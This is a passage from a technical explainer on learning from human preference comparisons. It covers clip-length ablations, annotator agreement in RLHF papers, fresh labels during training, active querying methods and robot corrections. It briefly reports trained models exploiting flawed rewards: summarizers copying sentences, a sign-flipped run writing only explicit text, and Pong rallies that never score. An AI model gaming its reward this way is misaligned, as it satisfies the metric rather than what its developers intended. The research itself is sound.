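The researchers then taught three behaviours that had no reward function, and gave the feedback themselves. Hopper learned to do one backflip after another from 900 comparisons, in less than an hour. Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot, learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. In Enduro, about 1,300 comparisons taught the car to stay level with the traffic instead of passing it. These tests come closest to the method's real purpose, though the only way to judge the results was to watch them.

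The experiments also showed that human judgement need not cost too much. Christiano and colleagues estimated that the computing for an Atari run cost about $25. Five thousand labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage.

### Clip length and exact scores

Christiano and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method one at a time to see which ones mattered. In these tests the program supplied all the labels, 700 for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. The results therefore show how much the system could learn from each kind of label, but not how hard each kind is for people to give.

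On the robot tasks, replacing clips with single frames made performance much worse, and matching the original result would have taken many more comparisons. Longer clips taught the system more per comparison but less per frame, so the best length depended on how long people needed to judge them. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening. Beyond a certain length, judging time grew roughly in proportion to clip length. The researchers aimed for the shortest length at which this was true, and used 1.5 seconds for robots and 1.7 for Atari.

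They also had the program report each clip's exact total reward and trained the reward network to predict it. An exact total contains more information than a comparison, but comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks. Rewards in those tasks vary widely in size, which probably made the totals hard to predict. Neither kind of label was consistently better in the Atari games, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign. Comparisons therefore had an advantage on the robot tasks even without human inconsistency.

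### The same question about text

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In two of their tasks, the model continued a passage from a book in either a "positive and happy" or a "vividly descriptive" style. Annotators needed time to read the passage, and giving them four continuations to choose from spread that time over more options, much as a longer clip spreads the time needed to work out what a robot is doing over more footage.

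Five thousand comparisons were enough to train a model to continue text in a chosen style. Annotators preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time when the target style was happy and 86% of the time when it was descriptive. Using 20,000 comparisons brought no clear improvement.

Summaries were harder. After 60,000 labels, the trained models, or "smart copiers," copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Annotators preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. But they chose a program that copied the first three sentences over the trained models 55% of the time for Reddit and 60% for news.

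Copying did keep the summaries accurate. When the researchers checked 30 from each source, they found 26 and 29 free of unsupported statements, compared with 6 of 30 for the original model. But they had wanted the model to paraphrase, and the annotators' choices had rewarded copying.

Low agreement between researchers and annotators was an early sign of this mismatch. The paper's main text puts it at 38% for sentiment and 46% for Reddit summaries. The appendix instead gives those figures as the agreement among the hired annotators, and puts agreement between researchers and annotators at 44% for sentiment and 38% for summaries.

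Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier project, tried to improve the labels. They showed annotators two summaries instead of four, trained them with detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. They also trained their models only on Reddit posts, where copying produces poor summaries. Annotators now agreed with researchers 77% of the time.

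For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues went back to showing annotators more options, asking them to rank four to nine answers, and covered a much wider range of tasks. The annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected comparisons during live conversations. Annotators at Anthropic chatted with a model that offered two replies at every turn, and the chat continued from the reply they chose. A conversation yielded about four comparisons. Annotators also marked how strongly they preferred a reply, but the researchers used this only to discard the weakest preferences and counted all the others equally.

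To collect data on harmful behaviour, Bai and colleagues asked annotators to provoke the model and pick the *more* harmful reply. In principle, a comparison carries the same information whether annotators pick the better or the worse reply. But the conversation continued from the reply they picked, so these conversations got steadily worse and contained few thoughtful replies to harmful requests. At one stage, many of the trained models recommended therapy to anyone who expressed even slight displeasure. Bai and colleagues advise others to have annotators choose the better reply.

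Raw agreement rates from these projects are hard to compare because two people guessing at random agree 25% of the time with four options and 50% with two. The last column below corrects for this by showing how far each rate is from chance towards perfect agreement.

| Project | Whose judgements | Options | Agreement | Distance from chance to perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, sentiment | Researchers and annotators | 4 | 38–44% | 17–25% |
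| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Researchers and annotators | 4 | 38–46% | 17–28% |
| Ziegler and colleagues, both tasks | Researchers with one another | 4 | about 60% | 47% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers and annotators | 2 | 77% | 54% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with one another | 2 | 73% | 46% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Annotators with one another | 2 | 73% | 45% |
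| Bai and colleagues | Researchers and annotators | 2 | 63% | 26% |

Researchers agreed with one another about as much in 2020 as in 2019, so judging summaries had probably not become easier. The hired annotators had learned to judge as the researchers did. It is unclear how much this improved the summaries, because Stiennon and colleagues also used larger models and changed the training algorithm.

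In the bottom row, Anthropic's annotators agreed with its researchers barely more than Ziegler's annotators had agreed with his team, partly because Bai and colleagues let them decide for themselves what "helpful" meant. Training on their choices still produced models that annotators strongly preferred. A model can therefore learn what annotators like even when their agreement with researchers is low, but what it learns may differ from what the researchers had in mind.

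### One score for a whole answer

A robot clip of 1.5 seconds contains between 15 and 60 steps. The 2017 reward network scores every step, and the sum goes into the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A over B) = σ( [r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + …] for clip A − [r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + …] for clip B )

For two answers to prompt x, the formula has just one score on each side:

P(A over B) = σ( r(x, y_A) − r(x, y_B) )

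The reward model scores the answer once it is complete. Ouyang and colleagues call this a bandit environment, after the slot machine, because each round has one prompt, one response and one reward.

Giving the whole answer one score avoids dividing a judgement among its steps. A comparison of clips only provides evidence about their total scores. If a three-step clip is worth 3 points, its steps could be worth 1, 1 and 1, or 5, −1 and −1, and both fit the comparison equally well. With clips, reinforcement learning then improves the policy using these poorly determined step scores, while with text it uses the whole-answer score, which the comparisons do provide evidence about.

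Text also makes the comparisons fairer, because a language model can answer the same prompt repeatedly. Christiano's clips usually began in different situations, so contractors were told to ignore how a player had got into trouble and judge only what happened next. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had proposed starting both clips from the same state, but that is hard with a robot.

The drawback is that a good answer with one false sentence gets a single lower score that doesn't show which sentence lowered it. Chaudhari and colleagues note that this late and sparse feedback makes reinforcement learning harder and increases the number of samples it needs. They consider this hard to avoid with text, since people are unlikely to judge unfinished sentences.

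The training algorithm makes up for some of the loss. Proximal policy optimisation uses a *value function*, a network that estimates from the text so far what reward the finished answer will get. If the estimate rises after a token, that token gets some of the credit. Stiennon and colleagues initialised this network as a copy of the reward model. Its estimates can help spread the final score over an answer, but they can't replace a person marking which sentence is false.

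Recent robotics research suggests that doing without step scores learned from clip comparisons may lose little. In PAWS, Taranovic and colleagues learned scores from comparisons of robot clips and used them in two ways. One version adjusted each action according to its own score, and the other adjusted every action in a clip according to the clip's total. With 500 comparisons, averaged over ten simulated robot-arm tasks, the first version succeeded 63% to 67% of the time, depending on the type of network, and the second 78%. A program made most of the comparisons, but ten people also gave 50 comparisons each on two of the tasks. With this human feedback, the better version of PAWS opened a door in 86% of attempts, against 77% for the best rival method.

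Treating each clip as a unit worked well partly because the clips came from four policies of different skill, so a clip tended to be good or bad throughout. Taranovic and colleagues expect finer scoring to work better when a clip mixes good and bad actions, as a long chatbot answer often does.

Some researchers have therefore tried to bring back more detailed feedback, as in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023). Lambert describes labels as fine as a single token, which give a richer signal but complicate data collection. He says developers have explored such alternatives much less than ordinary preferences.

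Bai and colleagues collected preferences at every turn of a conversation, which makes it possible again to assign credit to individual replies, though not to the sentences within them. According to Lambert, developers usually collect a preference only for the last reply. When they have one for every turn, they can split the conversation into several training examples. The practical difficulty is that the conversation cannot continue until someone has chosen a reply, so whoever writes the messages also has to judge the replies. Lambert credits John Schulman with asking whether one person should do both jobs, since people may favour replies that agree with what they have just written.

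### Fresh labels during training

In another of the 2017 tests, Christiano and colleagues gathered all the labels at the start instead of throughout training, and the results were poor. On Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward network had learned only part of the true reward. A beginner at Pong misses most balls and rarely scores, so the early clips probably taught the network a lot about losing points and little about winning them. No later labels corrected it as the policy's play improved.

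In the standard procedure of "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", people compared clips throughout training. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons used clips from an untrained policy, and the rest were collected at a gradually falling rate as the policy learned. On Atari, the reward network trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, so that new ones carried enough weight.

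A reward network that keeps getting corrections can guide one policy well and still describe the task poorly. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated Half-Cheetah alongside its reward network, then froze the network and used it to train a new policy from scratch. The more the first policy practised between rounds of labelling, the better it ran, but the worse the new one did. With more practice, nearly all the labelled clips showed good running. The researchers think the network therefore learned too little about the clumsy movements a new policy starts with. A developer who reuses an old reward model on a new language model may run a similar risk, although language models start out far more capable than a random robot policy.

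Ziegler and colleagues tested fresh labels on text by comparing two versions of their method. In one, they collected labels throughout training and retrained the reward model 19 times. In the other, they used only labels on the original model's output. Annotators liked both versions equally on the style tasks, possibly because those tasks needed few labels anyway. They preferred the version with fresh labels 65% of the time for news summaries. For Reddit summaries, they preferred it 71% of the time according to the paper's text, or 64% according to its results table.

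Ziegler and colleagues decided against continuous labelling. A bug in any part of the system stopped the whole run, and by the time they identified a poor annotator, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. They blame these problems in part for their failure to notice that annotators were rewarding copying. In one run, a coding error reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Annotators had been told to treat sexually explicit text as very bad, so the model learned to write only that. The researchers were asleep when this happened. They suggest giving annotators a way to halt a run, like the cord that workers can pull on a Toyota assembly line.

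They solved this by working in batches. They collected labels, trained a reward model, froze it, trained the policy, and then collected labels on the new policy's output. Stiennon and colleagues adopted batches the following year. Ouyang and colleagues could also repeat the cycle, but most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes two rounds of the same cycle with agents that built towers on request in a simulated world.

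Bai and colleagues ran the most informative test of fresh labels in a chatbot. For about five weeks, they gave annotators a newly trained model roughly once a week and collected 22,000 comparisons. They then trained two models on equal-sized datasets of about 44,000 comparisons. One dataset came entirely from the project's initial model. The other came in equal thirds from that model, a version that used a reward model to pick the best of several drafts (usually 16), and the weekly RLHF models. Annotators clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture.

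Because the datasets were equal in size, extra data cannot explain the second model's advantage, but better annotators might, since Bai and colleagues suspect that the quality of their workforce improved during the project. The test cannot separate the effect of the RLHF models' answers from the effect of the best-of-several drafts. Fresh comparisons were also harder to predict. The final reward model agreed with annotators on 74% of comparisons from the initial model but only 67% of those from the weekly models, whose answers were better and therefore harder to tell apart.

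A developer who cannot get new labels can rely more on the KL penalty, but keeping the policy close to its old behaviour limits how much it can improve.

For Llama 2 in 2023, Meta started with 1.5 million publicly available comparisons and kept them in the mixture while collecting new ones, typically every week, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Public research was slower to use newly collected labels. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) notes that Meta and Anthropic had not fully released their data and training details, and that researchers had hardly explored repeated labelling with direct preference optimisation, which normally uses a fixed dataset. The paper offers a recipe that others can reproduce.

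By 2026, according to Lambert, developers generally assume that the best preference data come from the model they are training or a closely related one. This is a looser standard than in 2017, when labels arrived while the policy was learning. Companies that sell human labels deliver them in weekly batches. A small contract, worth around $500,000, might run for six weeks. The first batches go largely to working out the instructions, and the buyer hopes to see a better model by the fourth or fifth batch. If the model has not improved by then, the contract continues, and annotators spend the last weeks comparing answers from a model its developers do not trust.

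There is little public evidence for this practice, given how much it costs. *RewardBench 2*, a 2025 study of reward models that Lambert cites, found that labels on a model's own answers matter for RLHF, but Lambert says the need for them is otherwise poorly documented. As of 2026, nobody had released an open model together with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it, so outsiders cannot repeat Bai's equal-sized comparison on a current model's data.

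## Choosing which comparison to ask for

A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, and often much less. When one of two chatbot answers is gibberish, for example, the developer learns almost nothing from the annotator's choice. Ideally, each question would rule out half of the remaining candidate reward functions, so ten questions could single out one from 1,024. *Active querying* tries to approach that ideal by letting the learning system choose its own questions. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) explains that roboticists adopted it because each comparison provides so little information and human data are expensive to collect.

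Language-model developers also pay for people's time, but most have trained their models without active querying. How much they lost by this depends on what makes a good question, and roboticists changed their minds about that between 2017 and 2019.

### Removing volume

In the method that Sadigh and colleagues published in 2017, the system designs each question from scratch. Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), describes how the system learns the way a person wants a simulated car to drive near another car. The reward is a weighted sum of five features: how close the car is to the edge of the road, how well it keeps to its lane, its speed, its heading and its distance from the other car. Because the system does not know the weights, it keeps a *belief* about them, a probability distribution over possible sets of weights. At first, it treats all sets of weights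 up to a fixed overall size as equally likely.

Each round has four steps:

1. The system draws a sample of weight sets from its belief.
2. It designs a question, which consists of a starting position, a course for the other car, and two alternative courses for the person's own car. The car must be physically able to drive both.
3. The person watches the two alternatives and picks one.
4. The system multiplies the probability of each weight set by the chance that someone with those weights would have given this answer, according to the Bradley-Terry formula.

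The multiplication shrinks every probability, and it shrinks those of weights that fit the answer badly by more. The total, which was 1, falls, and the amount lost is the *volume* that the answer removes. In the second step, the system looks for the question that makes the following score as large as possible:

min{ 1 − P(A), 1 − P(B) }

P(A) is the probability that the person picks A, averaged over the belief, and 1 − P(A) is the volume that this answer would remove. P(B) is defined the same way for B. The two probabilities add up to one, so the highest possible score is 0.5, which occurs when both answers are equally likely under the belief. Removing the most volume therefore means asking the question whose answer is hardest to predict.

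Most earlier methods picked their questions from a ready-made list. Sadigh expected this to work poorly for driving, because a list can hold only a few of the infinitely many paths a car can take. Designing new questions instead also lets the system ask about situations that rarely occur in recorded driving, such as a choice between two bad outcomes.

The method only looks one question ahead, but Sadigh proved that, given three times as many questions as the best possible strategy, it removes at least 95% as much volume. The proof assumes that the system finds the best question in every round, but a search through such a large space may miss it.

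In the simulations, a program with hidden weights answered the questions without mistakes. Sadigh measured how closely the system's belief pointed towards those weights, on a scale where the starting belief scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The full method scored higher than both a version that picked its questions from a list and one that drew two weight sets from its belief and showed the best drive under each (p < 0.0001 for both). In a further test, Sadigh dropped the requirement that each question show courses a car could drive. Choosing questions still helped, but designing them no longer beat picking them from a list. Designing questions therefore helped because good pairs of drivable courses are hard to find.

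Sadigh then ran a study in which real people each answered ten questions. Participants watched drives based on the learned weights, slightly altered weights and very different weights, and rated them on a seven-point scale. They tended to prefer the drives based on the learned weights. But the learned weights were very similar for most participants, which Sadigh attributes to the limited features and simulator, so the study does not show that the method can learn an individual's taste. It also did not compare chosen questions with random ones, so only the simulations provide evidence that choosing the questions helps.

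### Ten questions at a time

The person has to wait while each question is designed. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) reports an average of 79 seconds per question for the driving task and 189 seconds for a simulated swimmer. At 79 seconds each, 150 driving questions would involve more than three hours of waiting.

Bıyık and Sadigh reduced the wait by choosing ten questions at once. The simplest approach, taking the ten with the highest scores, often selects near-copies of the same question. If the system is unsure how much the person minds leaving the lane, all ten may be about that. Their best method, *successive elimination*, starts with the 200 highest-scoring questions from a ready-made list of 500,000. It finds the two most similar questions and discards the one with the lower score, repeating until ten are left.

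This cut the average time per driving question to 5.5 seconds, or about 14 minutes of waiting for 150 questions. Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge that the timing comparison somewhat favours the batches, because the one-at-a-time method searched for each question from scratch instead of using the list.

Choosing questions in batches takes more questions in principle, because the system has to choose the tenth question in a batch without knowing the answers to the first nine. In a simple test system, successive elimination needed fewer questions than random choice but more than the one-at-a-time method. The one-at-a-time method did poorly in Lunar Lander and in a task that involved tossing an object into a basket, possibly because its search settled on mediocre questions.

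Ten people then answered 150 questions chosen by successive elimination. About 70 were enough to produce safe and sensible driving. Most people's weights were again similar, but two people differed. One preferred a collision to leaving the road, and the other regarded some collisions as near misses that were acceptable for the sake of speed. Preferences varied more in the tossing task, since people disagreed about which of two baskets to aim for.

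Batches suit language-model training better than single questions because developers buy labels in batches anyway. Bıyık and Sadigh also point out that several people can answer a batch in parallel if the aim is not to learn one person's taste.

### Two questions with the same score

Removing volume turned out to be the wrong goal. Suppose a system considers two reward functions equally likely and can ask one of two questions. The first question shows the person two identical trajectories. In the second, the person would pick trajectory A with probability 0.9 under one reward function and 0.1 under the other.

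| | Identical trajectories | Different trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of "A" under reward 1 | 50% | 90% |
| Chance of "A" under reward 2 | 50% | 10% |
| System's prediction of "A" | 50% | 50% |
| Volume-removal score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of reward 1 after the answer "A" | 50% | 90% |
| Information gain | 0 bits | 0.53 bits |

If the person answers "A" to the first question, the probability of each reward function falls from 0.5 to 0.25. This removes half the volume, but the system learns nothing because the two reward functions are still equally likely. If the person answers "A" to the second question, the probabilities fall to 0.45 and 0.05. This also removes half the volume, but nearly all of it comes from the second reward function.

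*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proved that a question with identical options always gets the highest possible volume-removal score. The method had worked in practice only because its imperfect search usually found some other question. Sadigh was one of the researchers who found this flaw.

They replaced volume with *information gain*:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | w)

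H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits: 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is the system's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is how uncertain the answer would be if the weights w were known, averaged over the system's belief about w. For the identical trajectories, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is 0. For the different trajectories, the first term is still 1 bit, but the second is 0.47 because someone who knows the person's reward can predict a choice with nine-to-one odds fairly well, so the gain is 0.53 bits.

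When a question offers two options, the first term is largest for the questions that volume removal prefers. Volume removal lacks the second term, which lowers the score of questions that the person would find hard to answer.

Bıyık and colleagues illustrate this with a household robot learning its owner's favourite speed, which could be anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second. Under volume removal, the robot may ask the owner to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. The answer would halve the range, but the owner can't tell the two speeds apart. To add numbers to their example, suppose the owner's reward falls by one point for each metre per second away from the favourite speed, and β = 1. Choosing between 4.9 and 5.1 then yields about 0.007 bits of information, while choosing between 2.5 and 7.5 yields about 0.74 bits, yet volume removal gives both questions the same score.

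Information gain took no more computation than volume removal and learned faster in all four simulated tasks. Simulated users, who made mistakes according to the Boltzmann model, gave an average of 2.8 to 3.5 wrong answers with information gain and 5.1 to 6.0 with volume removal, depending on the task.

Fifteen people then tried both methods on the driving and tossing tasks, and twelve tried them on a Fetch robot, which has a single arm on a wheeled base. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In the two simulated tasks, they also saw fewer pairs that they could not tell apart, and they preferred the behaviour learned from the information-gain questions (p < 0.05).

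Bıyık and colleagues also worked out when to stop asking questions. They give each question a penalty, such as the time it takes to answer, and subtract it from the information gain. The system should stop once no question's information gain exceeds its penalty.

A question can be easy to answer and still seem odd. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021) write in *Here's What I've Learned* that people often find a robot's most informative questions arbitrary and misleading. They describe a robot that puts away dishes and has already learned where each one goes. Its owner sees only the next question, which may be about something else, and so can't tell how much the robot has learned. This matters to someone deciding whether to trust a robot at home, but much less to a paid annotator who will never use the finished model.

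### Why early RLHF did without it

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tried active querying by asking people to compare the pairs of clips on which their set of reward networks disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it gave worse results than choosing pairs at random. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), Gleave and Irving count it as an improvement in about three-quarters of the tasks.

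Choosing comparisons more carefully would also have saved little money. The labels for an Atari run cost about $36, so even a method that halved their number would have saved only $18. Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing human feedback further was already bringing diminishing returns. Their contractors needed only a few seconds to judge each comparison, whereas Sadigh's method could take over a minute to choose which comparison to ask for.

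The calculation is different for text, because reading takes longer than watching a clip. Gleave and Irving estimate that one person would need more than four years of full-time work to make 100,000 comparisons of summaries at five minutes each. They knew of no earlier attempt to choose questions actively when fine-tuning a language model. Irving had by then moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where Gleave, a Berkeley student, was an intern.

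They used the 92,858 training comparisons of Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected, and hid the labels. At each step, their program looked at 16 random pairs and chose one to reveal the label for, until it had 4,096 labels. It trained a reward model with 417 million parameters on the result. They tested three ways of choosing:

- the pair for which the reward model's prediction was closest to 50%
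- the pair that a randomly selected member of a group of reward models scored highest
- the pair on which the members of the group disagreed most

None of these did significantly better than choosing at random.

The first rule has the same weakness as volume removal. A prediction near 50% may mean that the reward model has more to learn, or that the two summaries are about equally good and annotators would split evenly. The label is very useful only in the first case. Pairs of summaries vary greatly in how evenly they divide annotators, so a program that chooses pairs with predictions near 50% wastes many of its questions on ties.

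Disagreement within a group of models should separate the two cases, much as information gain does. If the models have all learned that a pair is a tie, they will all predict 50%. Gleave and Irving investigated why this failed too by training a reward model on the full dataset and using it in place of the annotators. They then knew the exact probability of every answer, so they could check whether the group disagreed most where it was most wrong. The correlation between disagreement and error never exceeded 0.36, where 1 would be perfect.

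Gleave and Irving suspect that the models in the group were too alike. Each began as a copy of the same pretrained language model, with only its final layer set at random, so the models probably shared many of their mistakes. Gleave and Irving think that staying close to a pretrained model lets a developer learn a reward from few labels but makes it harder to find out which labels are missing. They suggest pretraining several smaller models instead of a single large one.

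They also suggest that the pairs in the dataset may all have been about equally informative, in which case no method could have beaten random choice by much. They add that a fixed set of pairs may hide some of the benefit, because a program that could create new pairs might find better questions. Sadigh's results with the simulated car make this plausible.

The problem was also much easier in robotics because Sadigh's method kept a probability distribution over only five reward weights. A computer could draw samples from it directly, which is impractical for a reward model with hundreds of millions of parameters.

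### Better answers or better questions?

Later researchers got better results. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), Dwaracherla and colleagues report that a system reached a high level of performance with far fewer questions when it chose them actively. Their best version used *double Thompson sampling*, in which the system draws two reward functions at random from its belief and asks the person to compare the best answer under each. As the belief narrows, both answers tend to be good. The belief came from an *epistemic neural network*, which estimates how uncertain its own predictions are.

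In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared this and other ways of choosing on a larger scale. They had 30 openly available language models answer some 60,000 prompts. Each method then picked two answers to each prompt, and another language model judged which was better. They used the resulting datasets to fine-tune a model with 8 billion parameters by direct preference optimisation, and separately to train reward models.

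The table gives the improvement over the starting model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the starting model averaged 0.506 on four language-model tests and scored 0.290 on the reward-model test. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 in the language-model average and below 0.02 in the reward-model score as noise.

| Which two answers the method compares | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
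|---|---|---|
| Two at random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| The pair with the most uncertain outcome | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two likely best answers (double Thompson sampling) | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| A likely best and a likely worst answer | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| The pair with the largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Always the same large and small model, with no judge | +0.137 | +0.100 |

The fourth and fifth methods are new. With 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons, they produced better fine-tuned models than random choice did with 60,000. This is the basis for the paper's claim that they need as little as one-sixth of the data. Reward models benefited less, and needed about 40,000 comparisons to match the results of a full dataset collected without active selection.

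Choosing the most uncertain pair, the method most similar to the robotics research, worked worse than choosing pairs at random for fine-tuning and made no clear difference to reward models. Double Thompson sampling did worse than random on both. Melikidze and colleagues explain that it finds good answers, but that comparisons between two good answers make poor training data. This does not necessarily contradict Dwaracherla and colleagues, because a method that helps a system find the best answers may still produce data of little use for training another model.

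The successful methods seem to resemble the easy questions of robotics, since both avoid pairs that are hard to tell apart. But the answer to an easy question in robotics must also be one the robot can't predict. Every possible owner can easily choose between 2.5 and 7.5 metres per second, but the robot can't predict the choice because it is uncertain which kind of owner it has. When a language model compares a probably excellent answer with a probably terrible one, it can usually predict the judge's choice. If it gives the better answer a 95% chance of winning, the judgement supplies at most 0.29 bits of information on average.

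Such a pair is still useful in direct preference optimisation because the model trains on the two texts themselves, making one more likely and the other less likely. If both are excellent, the model learns to avoid an excellent answer. A robot uses the comparison only to work out what its owner wants, and then plans its own behaviour, which need not resemble either trajectory. In both approaches, judges make fewer mistakes when the gap between the two options is large. Melikidze and colleagues give this cleaner signal as the main reason for their results.

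The last row of the table suggests that much of the gain in fine-tuning was possible without active querying. The method in that row always pairs an answer from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model with one from the 0.6-billion-parameter version, and assumes that the larger model's answer is better. It had the highest average score for fine-tuning without estimating uncertainty or querying for preferences. It was far worse for training reward models, and it also did poorly with two alternatives to direct preference optimisation. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to the lack of variety in a dataset that only compares the same two models.

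*ActiveUltraFeedback* also does little to resolve Gleave and Irving's doubts about uncertainty. Its group of small networks shares a single frozen language model, so the networks may also be too similar. The method that relied on uncertainty alone did not beat random choice by a clear margin, and the best methods may have succeeded mostly by predicting quality.

### Choosing among a model's own answers

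Another study from 2026, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues), found no consistent benefit from active selection. The researchers trained models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters by direct preference optimisation, using AI judges to compare fresh answers from the model in training. The active method picked the prompts on which the model's answers were least predictable, then the pairs of answers with the largest gap in reward, as estimated by the model itself. Models trained this way won no more comparisons than models trained with random selection, whether the judge was a weak reward model or GPT-5. Each cycle of choosing and training took about 20 times as long with the active method.

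This is surprising at first, because both studies favoured pairs with a large gap. The most likely explanation is that their answers came from different sources. Melikidze and colleagues had 30 models of very different abilities to choose from, so a random pair often missed the chance to compare a strong answer with a weak one. Oh and colleagues had only one model's answers to each prompt, which are probably much closer in quality, and they suggest that almost any pair of these is useful to learn from. Developers now generally prefer labels on their own model's answers, so the savings in *ActiveUltraFeedback* may be smaller in the setting that matters most to them.

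Active selection did prevent some failures. When Oh and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma-2B, to be harmless, some runs with random pairs collapsed. With one judge, the runs with random pairs lost an average of 9.6 percentage points on standard tests of ability, while those with active selection lost nothing. The differences were much smaller for stronger models. They tested only one active method and no model above 7 billion parameters, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from other methods or for larger models.

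Researchers are still working on better criteria. In COACT, Xu and colleagues supplement the selected pairs with others that the model labels itself. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue that many existing methods borrow their goals from the classical theory of experimental design, which does not account for how preferences work. Their two algorithms needed fewer labels than existing methods on real preference datasets.

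Most of the ideas in this newer research came from outside robotics. Melikidze and colleagues describe their task as a *duelling bandit* problem, in which a gambler plays two slot machines at a time and learns only which one paid more. Three of the methods they tested, including double Thompson sampling, come from research on that problem. That research is linked to preference-based reinforcement learning through Hüllermeier, one of the founders of preference-based reinforcement learning, who co-wrote the survey of duelling bandits that Melikidze and colleagues cite. Information gain also came from outside robotics. Bıyık and colleagues credit earlier work on active learning, some of it from 1992.

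### Active querying in released models

Openly documented training pipelines use simpler rules to choose comparisons. According to Melikidze and colleagues, the preference data for Zephyr, Tülu 3 and Olmo 2 came from pipelines that treat every prompt the same way. Several models answer, a judge scores the answers, and a fixed rule picks the pair. Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 used the rule that pairs a large model's answer with a small model's. None of these methods uses the reward model's uncertainty to choose comparisons.

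Developers do choose their comparisons in a looser sense. Bai and colleagues gave annotators a newly trained model each week, which directed their effort towards answers that the old labels did not cover. This requires no estimate of uncertainty and may capture part of the benefit of a more elaborate method.

AI judges also reduce the money saved by avoiding a label, because a label from a language model costs much less than five minutes of a person's time. The active methods also need extra computing. *ActiveUltraFeedback* has 30 models answer every prompt before it picks two of the answers, so it saves judgements rather than computing. Melikidze and colleagues expect active selection to be most useful where good labels are expensive, as in specialist fields and languages with little available text. They have not yet tested it there, or with human annotators.

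## Corrections, demonstrations and other kinds of feedback

Pushing a robot arm can provide more information than choosing between two paths, because a push has a direction and a size. An annotator who rewrites a chatbot's answer makes a similar correction. Roboticists use corrections as evidence about the reward, so one push can change what a robot does in situations where nobody has corrected it. Language-model developers have mostly used corrected text just as a better answer to the same prompt.

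### Slightly better paths

In *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (2013), Jain, Wojcik and colleagues had people improve the paths that a Baxter robot proposed for moving groceries at a checkout. A user could look through the robot's other candidate paths in a simulator and click on the first one that was better, or take hold of the arm, which supported its own weight, and move a single point of the path.

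The robot scores each path with a weighted sum of features, and after each improvement it changes the weights w:

w ← w + Φ(improved path) − Φ(proposed path)

If the improved path keeps a knife further from people, the algorithm increases the weight on that distance. This rule came from outside robotics. Thorsten Joachims, one of Jain's co-authors, had published it with a colleague in 2012 as a general method for learning from small improvements. Jain and colleagues compare their users to people searching the web, who would struggle to name the best page but can easily rank the results they see.

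The improvements can be small. If they close, on average, at least a fraction α of the gap in score between the proposed path and the best one, the robot's average shortfall over T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/(α√T). Halving α from a fifth to a tenth therefore quadruples the number of rounds needed for the same guarantee.

Jain and colleagues also tested a method that treated every improved path as the best possible one. They scored each method's choices against an expert's ratings of 1,300 paths, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Over 20 rounds of feedback, their own method averaged 0.89 and the other averaged 0.45, below a planner with hand-written rules (0.57). The improved paths contradicted one another when each was taken as ideal. Developers face the same choice with edited text, which they can treat either as the right answer or only as a better one.

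Five people then trained the real robot on ten tasks. On average, they needed about three clicks, two adjustments of the arm and five and a half minutes per task. They mostly used clicks for easy tasks and moved the arm by hand for harder ones.

### How a push changes the reward

Jain's robot used a correction to do better on its next attempt. Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, wanted an arm to change its behaviour partway through a task. The usual controller lets an arm give way like a spring and then return to its planned path, so the person has to keep pushing. Their arm instead takes a push as a sign that its reward weights are wrong, and responds in four steps:

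1. **Spread the push along the path.** The program looks for a smooth path that passes through the pushed point and keeps the original start and end. Suppose five points on the path are all 50 cm above the table, and the person pushes the middle one down by 20 cm. With the measure of smoothness in Losey and colleagues' later version, the new heights are 50, 40, 30, 40 and 50 cm. Moving only the middle point would produce a sudden dip.
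2. **Compare the features** of the new path with those of the planned one.
3. **Change the weights** by a step size α times the difference.
4. **Plan the rest of the movement again** with the new weights.

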